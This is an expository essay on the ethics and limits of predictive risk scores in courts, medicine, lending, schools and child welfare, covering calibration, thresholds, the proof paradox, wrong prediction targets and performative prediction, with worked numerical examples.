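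A scoring system seems to do what Jeffrey wanted, because it reports a probability and leaves the decision to others. If it gives a defendant a 0.7 probability of reoffending, a court can require 0.8 for detention while a charity offers help to anyone above 0.3. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that such systems are still value-laden in much the way human decisions are, because their designers have to make trade-offs. He also examines *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, with warnings about their limits. The court allowed this even though the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, which prevents defendants from finding out which values, if any, shaped their scores.

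The outcome a developer chooses to predict can change which defendant ranks as more dangerous. Suppose one defendant has a 60 percent chance of a new arrest, nearly always for drug possession, and a 2 percent chance of a violent crime. Another has a 20 percent chance of a new arrest and a 10 percent chance of a violent crime. The first ranks higher if the developer predicts any arrest, but the second ranks higher if the developer predicts violent crime. Both scores can be perfectly calibrated, so the choice between them depends on which outcomes the court has reason to prevent.

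Choices about data are similar to the choices about borderline slides. Someone has to decide whether an arrest for a missed hearing counts as re-offending, and whether to keep a case when the match between the court file and the jail file is doubtful. A judge who sees a probability of 0.7 can't reverse those decisions by moving her threshold.

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, finds values in the loss function, the formula that tells a system during training how bad each error is. He argues that developers of yes-or-no classifiers must make social value judgments to set the costs of the two errors. A short calculation shows what this can do to a score. Suppose a share q of similar people is positive, and the developer counts squared errors on positives k times. A score of p then has an average penalty of

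kq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest at

p = kq / (kq + 1 − q).

If the developer counts a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm (k = 4), people whose true rate is 20 percent score 0.5, and those whose true rate is 70 percent score 0.90. A judge who flags everyone above 0.5 is therefore using a cutoff of 20 percent, though she may think she is treating the two errors as equally bad.

A developer who wants probabilities can avoid this problem by setting k = 1, so that the formula gives p = q, and leaving the costs of error to the user, as Jeffrey proposed. The loss function still matters when the model is too simple to give everyone the right score, as with the straight line fitted to earlier arrests, because it affects whose scores are wrong. Sterkenburg takes a similarly moderate view of the whole field in *Values in Machine Learning*. He thinks that some arguments that learning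 algorithms must be value-laden are too hasty, since developers often have good scientific reasons for their methods, but that putting those methods into practice inevitably brings in other values.

Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* goes further and argues that values affect a system's internal design, as well as its data and the decisions people base on it. As Sterkenburg recounts, one of Johnson's examples is a sleeping drug that regulators approved although its trials had ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Assuming that one dose suits everyone made the analysis simpler, but women took doses that were too high. Simplicity was therefore not a purely scientific virtue here, because women bore the errors it caused.

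The form in which advisers have to state their results can also require a value judgment, and Steele uses this point to defend Rudner's conclusion in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. If a court accepts only "low", "medium" or "high", an analyst whose estimate is near a boundary has to round it up or down, and the two possible mistakes have different consequences.

### The likeliest label and the risk

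Many medical AI systems don't report probabilities at all. They name the most likely diagnosis and pass it on. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, show with invented figures how much this can hide. A patient arrives at an emergency department with chest discomfort, and the system considers five causes. The third column gives the chance that a patient who actually has the condition will die or suffer a cardiac arrest within 30 days:

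| Cause | Probability | Risk with this cause | Expected events per 1,000 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux or similar | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Aortic dissection | 4% | 50% | 20 |

Reflux is the most likely single cause, so a system graded by hit rate should name it. That diagnosis alone implies a 0.1 percent risk of death or cardiac arrest. The patient's actual risk is 5.57 percent, more than fifty times as high, because it is the average of the risks for all five causes, weighted by their probabilities. A tear in the aorta has a probability of only 4 percent but accounts for over a third of the expected deaths and cardiac arrests.

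Humpherys and Jones distinguish two errors here. The first is reporting only the label, which discards the 30 percent probability of a serious cause. The second is looking up the risk for patients with reflux, when this patient only probably has it. A hospital could correct the second error by recording what happened to earlier patients whom the system *labeled* as having reflux, some of whom will have had a torn aorta. But it could not recover the discarded probability this way, because two patients with the same label can have very different risks.

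The same patient shows how an insurer can go wrong. Suppose it pays for a scan when the 30-day risk is at least 2 percent:

- If it reads only the diagnosis code for reflux, it finds a risk of 0.1 percent and refuses.
- If it receives probabilities for the two harmless causes only, and rescales them to add up to 100 percent, it again finds 0.1 percent and refuses.
- If it learns that 30 percent of the probability belongs to unlisted causes with risks between 10 and 50 percent, it can work out that the total risk is between 3.1 and 15.1 percent, and it pays.
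- If it sees all five causes but requires a serious one to be more likely than not, it refuses.

The last rule uses the wrong criterion, though it seems careful. A 30 percent chance of a potentially fatal condition is ample reason for a scan.

A small gap can also move a patient across a threshold. In a second example, a system gives a breast image a 70 percent chance of belonging to the category "probably benign" and a 30 percent chance of belonging to the next category up. If cancer rates in the two categories are 1 and 6 percent, the woman's risk is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5 percent, above the 2 percent ceiling for "probably benign". Her risk is above that ceiling unless the system is at least 80 percent sure of the lower category.

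These averages are reliable only if the system's probabilities are right for the patients it now sees. If the breast system came from a clinic where 10 percent of images belonged to the higher category but is used at one where 40 percent do, the same image implies a risk of 4.6 percent. The risk for each diagnosis must also fit the individual patient. If this patient's own risk from acute coronary syndrome were 5 percent instead of 15, her total would drop to 3.8 percent. Even a well-calibrated diagnostic system can therefore produce a poor estimate of risk, and Humpherys and Jones accept that a well-chosen label will sometimes do better.

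### When a high probability seems too little

A probability and a threshold seem to be enough to decide whether to order a scan, but often not to reach a verdict. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organizers sue one spectator, and these numbers are their only evidence. In an American civil case the plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely than not, and the chance that this man sneaked in is 50.1 percent. By the same reasoning the organizers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. If 990 people had sneaked in, the probability would be 99 percent, but many people would still think it wrong to hold him liable on the numbers alone.

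A similar puzzle involves a bus that hits a pedestrian at night. If the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the buses in town, most people think the company shouldn't have to pay. Now suppose that half the buses are blue, and a witness who identifies colors correctly 80 percent of the time says the bus was blue. The probability is again 80 percent, but a verdict against the company seems acceptable. Legal scholars call this the proof paradox, and there are several explanations for it.

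#### A causal link

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished eyewitness testimony from market share by whether each has an appropriate causal connection to the accident. The witness's testimony does, because she says "blue" as a result of a blue bus being there. The company's market share does not, since it would be the same whichever bus had hit the pedestrian.

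A future crime can't have caused the evidence in a bail hearing, but the two can still be causally linked if they share a cause. An addiction, for example, might have led to a defendant's earlier arrests and might also lead to the next one. On this reading of the account, a lender could use a borrower's missed payments, which may have the same cause as a future default, but perhaps not the default rate in her neighborhood. The distinction seems out of place in medicine, where a doctor would do worse by ignoring how common a disease is at a patient's age because that rate has no causal link to the patient.

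#### Sensitivity

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that good legal evidence is sensitive, meaning we would probably not have it if the claim were false. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so. If the man at the rodeo had bought a ticket, the organizers would have had almost the same numbers. A DNA match passes this test even though its weight comes from statistics, because a sample from someone else would probably not have matched.

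Risk scores nearly always fail the test, because many people who turn out negative have the same score as people who turn out positive. But any prediction from present facts has this problem, including a judge's hunch and a doctor's prognosis. The test would forbid acting on any forecast if it were taken as a general rule.

Enoch and his co-authors argue that courts need sensitivity to give people a reason to obey the law; they don't value it for its own sake. If a court fines everyone at the rodeo, a man who buys a ticket is fined anyway, so he has no incentive to buy one. The same argument applies to some uses of scores, though incentives hardly matter for a patient with chest pain. A borrower who knows that paying her bills will raise her score has an incentive to pay them, but not if the lender looks only at her address. A defendant whose score depends on his age and past arrests can't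 lower it by behaving well this year.

#### Treating people as individuals

The third explanation is that the court in the rodeo case judges a man by what other people did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views of what it would take to treat people as individuals. Some philosophers would forbid judgments based on membership in certain groups. Others want more specific statistics, which leads back to the reference class problem. Benjamin Eidelson permits generalizations about race or sex provided the decision-maker also considers how the person has used his autonomy, for example by leaving a gang. On his view, a court could use a risk score but could not rely on it alone.

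Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, has long doubted that evidence divides neatly into statistical and individual kinds. Trust in the witness to the bus accident also depends on how often people like her are right. This objection weakens the idea that individual evidence involves no generalization, but it doesn't explain why the two bus cases feel so different.

None of the three explanations shows that risk scores are always illegitimate. A verdict blames someone for a past act, while a doctor who orders a scan at a risk of 5.57 percent is trying to help the patient and doesn't accuse her of anything. A loan falls between these cases, since a refusal harms the applicant but a lender doesn't owe everyone credit. Bail is the hardest case. Detention before trial is officially not punishment, but the court locks a person up for the benefit of others because of something he may never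 do. People who think detention is more like a sentence than like quarantine have more reason to require something beyond a high score.

### Whether moral stakes affect belief

A belief based on statistics can seem to wrong someone even when it leads to no verdict or sentence. A woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington took the Black historian John Hope Franklin for an attendant, and statistics might have supported her guess. Suppose that 18 of the 20 Black men in the building were staff, as were 18 of the 180 white men. A guest who uses race gives each Black man a 0.9 probability of being staff and each white man 0.1, for a Brier score of 0.09. A guest who ignores race gives everyone 0.18, for a worse Brier score of 0.15. Tamar Gendler used the Franklin case in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) to argue that ignoring such base rates makes judgments less accurate. She thought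 that using them also causes errors, because people who absorb racial associations go on to make other mistakes, such as misreading faces. She concluded that in a society divided by race, people's judgments suffer whether they use the base rates or ignore them.

Defenders of moral encroachment deny that the guest faces a choice between justified belief and decency. They hold that moral considerations affect what a person may rationally believe, or what she knows, even if her evidence stays the same. They differ about how:

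- Rima Basu argues that beliefs themselves can wrong people, and that a belief which risks doing so needs stronger evidence. One of her cases is a waiter who has good statistics on tipping and concludes that a Black diner will tip badly.
- Sarah Moss argues that people often have a moral duty to keep in mind that someone may be an exception to a generalization. While the guest keeps that possibility in mind, she doesn't know that Franklin is an attendant, however high the probability.
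- Renée Jorgensen Bolinger leaves degrees of belief alone and applies the higher standard to acceptance, which means treating something as settled and ignoring the chance of error. She stresses that the errors add up. If twenty guests each rely on a 90 percent probability, Franklin has to correct all twenty.

Bolinger's view of the dinner guest is close to Rudner's view of the scientist, and it fits risk scores best. A judge can assign a defendant a 0.7 probability of reoffending and still refuse to treat him as a future criminal, just as the guest can think Franklin is probably an attendant and still ask before handing him her ticket.

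Opponents of encroachment reply that only evidence bears on what to believe, and that morality governs what people do and how carefully they investigate. Georgi Gardiner (2018) adds that racist beliefs are usually badly supported anyway. That is true of the real case, because Franklin later wrote that all the club's attendants wore uniforms and he did not, so the woman had strong evidence that he wasn't an attendant. The philosophical dispute needs a version of the case without uniforms. In that version, opponents will say that the guest may believe what the numbers support but should not act on that belief without asking.

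The two sides largely agree that the designer of a scoring system should keep the scores accurate and build any caution into the decision threshold. Suppose a developer, worried about wronging group A, lowered its members' scores from 0.7 to 0.5. The scores would no longer be calibrated, and someone using them to offer help would underestimate how many members needed it. Raising the threshold for harmful decisions would give the group the same protection while keeping the scores accurate.

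### Different thresholds for different groups

If the threshold should depend on how much harm errors do, and that harm differs between groups, a single threshold for everyone may be wrong. Robert Long rejects equal error rates as a test of fairness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that fairness requires giving the risk and harm of error equal weight for each group, so institutions should set different thresholds where the harm differs. Needlessly high bail, for instance, may do more harm to people who are already poor.

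Suppose a miss does 1 unit of harm in both groups of the worked example, and a needless detention does 1 unit in group B but 3 in group A, where more people would lose a job or a home. The threshold is then 0.5 for B and 0.75 for A. If the court used 0.5 for both groups, the 180 needless detentions and 80 misses in A would do 180 × 3 + 80 = 620 units of harm. At 0.75 it would flag nobody in A, and the 500 misses would do 500 units. Aziz Huq, in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), also counts the effects of detention on families and neighborhoods. He thinks these effects weigh more heavily on Black communities, which could justify a higher threshold for Black defendants.

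The threshold depends on the ratio of the two costs, so a higher cost of detention in A doesn't by itself justify a different threshold there. If most crime happens between neighbors, a miss in A also harms people in A. If that miss also costs 3, the threshold returns to 0.5. An advocate of separate thresholds therefore has to measure the harm that crime does to a neighborhood as well as the harm that detention does.

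The main objection to separate thresholds, raised by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, is that they treat people with the same risk differently because of their group. A court might jail a man from group B who has a job and three children, and release a man from group A who has the same score but no job or children. The average harm in each group would not justify that difference to the first man. American constitutional law also makes explicit racial classifications by the government very hard to defend.

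A court can answer much of this objection by considering how much detention would harm each person. Suppose half of A's high scorers and a quarter of B's would lose their jobs if detained, and the court uses a threshold of 0.75 for those people and 0.5 for everyone else. It then flags 300 people in A and 150 in B. More people in A benefit, but any two defendants with the same risk and the same amount to lose receive the same decision. The neighborhood effects Huq describes are harder to handle this way, because they depend on how many people a court detains in one place, not on any one defendant's circumstances. The case for a group threshold is strongest there, though a court could base the threshold on the neighborhood's detention rate instead of race.

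## When more accurate predictions improve outcomes

A threshold determines when a court or hospital acts, but the action may do no good. The practical argument for accurate systems assumes that better estimates lead to better decisions, which lead to better outcomes. Narayanan doubts this, and sees at best a "nebulous relationship" between an algorithm's statistics and what happens to people. The argument can fail at several points, even for a calibrated system with a good Brier score.

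### The wrong target

American health systems use algorithms to pick patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm meant to find the patients who most needed care. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's costs instead. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, because Black patients have less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

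Suppose two women have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees her doctors regularly, and her care costs $10,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic and misses appointments, and her care costs $6,000. If predictions are perfectly accurate, a program that admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 will always accept the first woman and reject the second. A cruder model might have overestimated the second woman's cost and gotten her admitted.

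Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the score was calibrated within each group for cost, its target. The usual checks would not have exposed the bias, which appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with measures of health.

Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the finding on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), a re-audit with synthetic data, compared two models that differed only in their target. The one trained to predict health instead of cost had a much smaller racial gap. The audit also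 found that the commercial score underestimated illness in a set of patients with hypertension, whatever their race. That set contained 49 percent of the Black patients' records and 33 percent of the white patients', so the error affected Black patients more often.

Other systems have similar gaps between goal and target. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, list several:

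| System | What its users want to know | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical need | Health care costs |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or repeated referrals within two years |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Risk of suicide | An earlier assessment of high risk |

The Allegheny tool's target includes foster care placements, which the child welfare system itself makes. A model can predict those placements well by learning officials' habits, whether or not the habits protect children. Changing the target helps only if the records contain a measure closer to the real goal. Even a count of chronic conditions leaves out illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed.

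### Outcomes that are hard to predict

With the right target, accuracy may still be out of reach. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Participants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15:

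- the child's school grades
- the child's perseverance, or "grit"
- whether the family had suffered material hardship
- whether it had faced eviction
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the caregiver had taken job training

The organizers gave 160 teams the age-15 outcomes for half the families and graded their predictions on the other half. The measure was R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for. It is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best teams reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11 percent smaller than if the average were predicted for everyone, because √0.8 is 0.89. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best teams.

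To find out why, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They concluded that researchers should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), Jacobsen and Kohli cite a growing body of research suggesting that many parts of people's lives may be hard to predict by any method.

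Predictions with a low R² can still improve decisions. In the worked population, the scores of 0.7 and 0.2 have an R² of only 0.25 (resolution of 0.06 divided by uncertainty of 0.24), but using them cuts a court's mistakes from 800 to 480. The greater danger is that a buyer expects more accuracy than a system has. Epic, a health software company, claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

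### Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of acting

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. A person who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, since the umbrella won't affect the weather. But to decide whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought, a person needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which no forecast, however accurate, can show.

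Kleinberg and his co-authors argue that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a prediction of rain. Their main example is hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who will die soon after the operation. Wang and colleagues dispute this example. In their own survey, they found no case where the best action could be chosen without studying cause and effect.

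Often the best person to help isn't the one at greatest risk. Let r₀ be a student's risk of dropping out without tutoring and r₁ the risk with it. The benefit of tutoring is r₀ − r₁, but an ordinary risk score estimates only the risk under past practice. Suppose a school has tutors for 100 students and must choose between two groups:

| 100 students who | Risk without tutoring | Risk with tutoring | Dropouts prevented |
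|---|---|---|---|
| plan to move to another city | 70% | 65% | 5 |
| are failing mathematics | 40% | 20% | 20 |

If the school used a perfectly calibrated risk score, it would assign the tutors to the first group and prevent a quarter as many dropouts as it would by assigning them to the second. Making the score more accurate wouldn't help. The school needs to estimate how much tutoring reduces the risk of dropping out, which requires an experiment or strong assumptions about past data.

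Old records also contain the effects of old decisions. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital algorithm that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld that care from the patients who had been benefiting from it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

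*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and three co-authors, gives a general account of predictions that affect their own outcomes, as a bank's default scores can. Suppose a bank gives everyone the same default score s and charges more interest when s is higher, so that the actual default rate is 0.1 + 0.5s. If the bank starts with a score of 0.1, 15 percent of borrowers default. It retrains its model and predicts 0.15, and 17.5 percent default. With further retraining, the scores keep rising toward 0.2, where the prediction matches the result, since 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

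Perdomo and his co-authors call this a performatively stable point, because retraining on the new data no longer changes the model. The score is perfectly calibrated at this point, but only 10 percent of borrowers would default without the extra interest, so the bank's response to its own predictions causes half the defaults.

A stable model need not be the most accurate one either. The expected Brier score is

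(s − q)² + q(1 − q), with q = 0.1 + 0.5s,

which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.3s. It is 0.16 at the stable point but only 0.10 if the bank gives everyone a score of 0, although that score understates the risk. In this example, greater accuracy happens to go with fewer defaults. It can also go the other way. A bank that offered terms nobody could repay, and predicted that everyone would default, would have a perfect Brier score.

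One remedy is to keep some cases, called a hold-out set, free of the model's influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes doing this for a model that predicts hospital readmission, with doctors withholding the treatment the model recommends from some patients. The hospital can then see what happens without the treatment, but those patients may miss care that would have helped them.

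#### Harmful models that still look accurate

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients without becoming less accurate. In their example, a hospital wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only patients with a good prognosis. The model gives patients with fast-growing tumors a worse prognosis, but these tumors respond better to radiotherapy.

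As a hypothetical example, suppose a hospital has 100 patients with each kind of tumor and used to treat them all. Of those with slow-growing tumors, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40 survive six months with treatment and 20 without. The model learns from the old records to give slow-growing tumors a score of 0.6 and fast-growing tumors a score of 0.4, and the hospital stops treating anyone who scores below 0.5.

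| | Before the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumors | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumors | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 70% |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 |

When the hospital withholds treatment, twenty more people die within six months. Every measure of accuracy improves, because the two groups' outcomes now differ more and are easier to predict.

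A helpful model can appear inaccurate because doctors act on its predictions and change the outcomes. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and a new model leads doctors to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Both groups now have 20 heart attacks, and the model's AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.50. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw the model.

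Calibration does detect the change in the cancer example, since patients who score 0.4 now survive only 20 percent of the time. But good calibration isn't a sign of success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has made no difference to outcomes, because the survival rate for every kind of patient must be the same in both periods. Either the model didn't change the treatment, or the change didn't affect survival.

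Their theorems show that accuracy alone can't rule out such harm, but not how common it is, because they assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some doctors access to the model and comparing their patients' results with those of other doctors' patients. They also recommend models that predict outcomes under a stated treatment. A model that estimated survival with and without radiotherapy would have directed the treatment to the patients with fast-growing tumors.

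### Spending on prediction or on help

Even a model that does good may not be the best use of the money. An agency that wants to reach more people in need can improve its predictions or hire more staff. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two with the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = gain from expanding access / gain from better prediction.

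An agency should expand access rather than improve its predictions when expanding access produces a larger increase, per dollar spent, in the share of people in need whom the agency finds.

Suppose the positives in the example population are people who need help, and an agency can interview only some of the 2,000 people. It could hire staff for 200 more interviews or buy the better system described earlier, which assigns scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

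| Interviews now | Share of need found | With 200 more interviews | With better scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 35% | 52.5% | 45% | 1.75 |
| 800 | 70% | 75% | 85% | 0.33 |

With 400 interviews, the agency finds 280 of the 800 people in need. Another 200 interviews would raise this to 420, and better scores would raise it to 360. These are gains of 17.5 and 10 percentage points, so the ratio is 1.75, and the agency should hire staff unless they cost more than 1.75 times as much as the new system. With 800 interviews, better scores would find more people than extra interviews would, because the agency has run out of people who score 0.7 and the extra interviews go to people who score 0.2.

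The ratio depends on the size of the two steps, and this new system takes a very large one, raising R² from 0.25 to 0.63. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues instead compare small steps of equal size, such as one more percentage point of capacity and 0.01 more R². Assuming that outcomes and errors follow bell curves, they find that adding capacity helps more whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, between 3 and 50 percent of people are in need, and the agency can't screen more people than are in need. Better prediction matters most when R² is close to 0, or when it is close to 1 and the agency can screen about as many people as are in need.

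#### German jobseekers

One study used administrative records of 274,515 German jobseekers to predict how long each person would stay unemployed. Its model had an R² of 0.15. About 15 percent of spells lasted over a year, the legal definition of long-term unemployment. An office that screened the 10 percent of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would find 28 percent of the long-term unemployed, compared with 10 percent if it chose at random. It would find 56 percent by screening 25 percent of jobseekers, and would have to screen about 40 percent to find three-quarters.

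A decision tree small enough to fit on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 percent fewer of the highest-risk people than the full model. An employment office could explain the tree to caseworkers and perhaps spend the savings on more interviews.

These figures measure how many people who need help are found, but not how many are then helped into work. They also leave out any harm from screening someone who doesn't need help. That omission is reasonable when screening leads to job counseling, but not when it leads to an investigation of a family or a night in jail.

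#### Dropouts in Wisconsin

Wisconsin launched an early warning system for school dropout in 2012, partly to reduce racial gaps in achievement. It scored more than 225,000 students in grades six to nine, according to *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020). Perdomo and three co-authors evaluated nearly a decade of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). They found that the system ranked students accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

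One reason may be that schools didn't know what to do with the scores. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that the state gave schools no guidance on how to act on a score and collected no systematic data on what they did. But *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that such systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure elsewhere.

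Perdomo and his co-authors also argued that the state could have targeted help just as well by school and district, without scoring individual students. Suppose 60 percent of students drop out at one school and 10 percent at every other. Helping everyone at the first school reaches six future dropouts for every ten students helped and requires no personal data, but at-risk students at the other schools get nothing. In the model that Jacobsen and Kohli study, helping whole groups works better than picking individuals when budgets are small, data are expensive, inequality is high and individual outcomes are hard to predict.

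#### The cost of waiting

Better predictions also take time, because a school learns more about its students each year. But Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) show in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* that waiting can make students harder to rank by risk. The students at highest risk are the easiest to recognize and also the first to leave, and those who remain are more alike.

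Suppose 50 students have a 50 percent chance of dropping out each year, and another 50 have a 10 percent chance. A school has 50 places in a program that prevents dropout completely, and it wants to reduce dropout over the next two years. If it acts now with imperfect predictions, it might choose 40 high-risk students and 10 low-risk ones. If it waits a year, it will know exactly which students are high-risk, but only 25 of them will be left.

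| Policy | Calculation | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, imperfect predictions | 40 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.19 | 32 |
| Act now, choose at random | 25 × 0.75 + 25 × 0.19 | 23.5 |
| Wait a year, perfect predictions | 25 × 0.5 + 25 × 0.1 | 15 |

Here even a lottery now does better than perfect knowledge a year later. In the model that Shirali and colleagues use, the ranking at time t can improve with another round of data only if, roughly,

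variance of the risks / (1 − average risk)² < C/t,

where C is a constant. The right side shrinks as data accumulate, so the more unequal the risks, the sooner waiting stops helping. A large budget is another reason to act early. The model assumes that each person's risk stays the same, and the argument is much weaker if a program is expensive and works only for a few people whom the school can't yet identify.

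### Whether staff act on the scores

In many agencies, a person sees the algorithm's score and then decides. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' meetings about 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect in Douglas County, Colorado. For some reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Teams discussed each report before looking at any score.

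The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but mostly ignored those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the probability behind each score, which was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a 20. The caseworkers discussed only the score. They never questioned a score that agreed with their decision, and they usually explained away one that disagreed, for example by saying that it gave too much weight to a family's history. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a high score had changed, and no significant link between scores and decisions.

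The caseworkers had some good reasons. The tool used 460 facts from past records but nothing from the new report, so a team that had just read about a child's injury knew something relevant that the score left out, as in the broken-leg problem. But they looked for the tool's limits only when they disagreed with its score, which is a poor way to find its errors. The study covers one county soon after the county introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

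Staff elsewhere have used scores more effectively. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later maltreatment referrals fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Later referrals are an imperfect measure of harm, but this result is much better evidence that a score helps children than its AUC would be. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann 2024) reports a smaller change across 121 counties in eight states, where adopting such tools reduced the number of investigated children with confirmed maltreatment by about 1 percent, mainly among lower-risk, Hispanic and Black children.

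The two trials' results may differ because the Douglas County teams saw the score only after forming a view. If so, changing when staff see a score could matter more than making it more accurate.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues combine many of these problems into a general argument. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person from the prediction. From 387 articles, reports and web pages they collected 47 possible examples and studied eight in depth, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and ImpactPro. They looked for seven flaws in each. Four are the gap between prediction and intervention, the wrong target, the limits of prediction, and unequal performance between groups. The other three are:

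- *A change of setting.* Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent re-offending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts detain too many people.
- *No real way to appeal.* A Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud led officials to accuse 30,000 parents wrongly, and many could not correct the data behind the accusation. The government eventually resigned.
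- *Gaming and bad incentives.* American officials considered giving donated kidneys to the patients who would live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would then have had a better chance of one, which would have weakened their reason to protect their kidneys. Officials rejected the plan partly for this reason.

Wang and colleagues found full or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They argue that technical repairs can't remove the flaws without giving up the low cost, speed and apparent objectivity that make the approach attractive. For example, a bank could run experiments to learn how its loan terms affect repayment, but it would wait years for the results. In a 2023 draft, they concluded that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so a developer must justify one before anyone uses it. In the published abstract, they write instead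 that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

The evidence is less uniform than that result suggests. "Partial" evidence can come from a similar system or from the researchers' own analysis, and all the evidence for Velogica, a life insurance tool, is partial. Showing that a flaw exists also doesn't show how much harm it does. Wang and colleagues accept that the stakes matter. A court that jails people needs far more justification than a travel agency that predicts who may want a vacation.

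One reply is that the alternatives to algorithms should face the same tests. A judge who decides bail without a tool is also making a prediction, with no agreed target and often no record of her accuracy. She also rarely learns what her decision caused. Conversable Economist's *The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025) summarizes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that algorithms can avoid the biases and inconsistency of human decisions. Statistical rules also usually match or beat experts at prediction. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this case for algorithms the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people.

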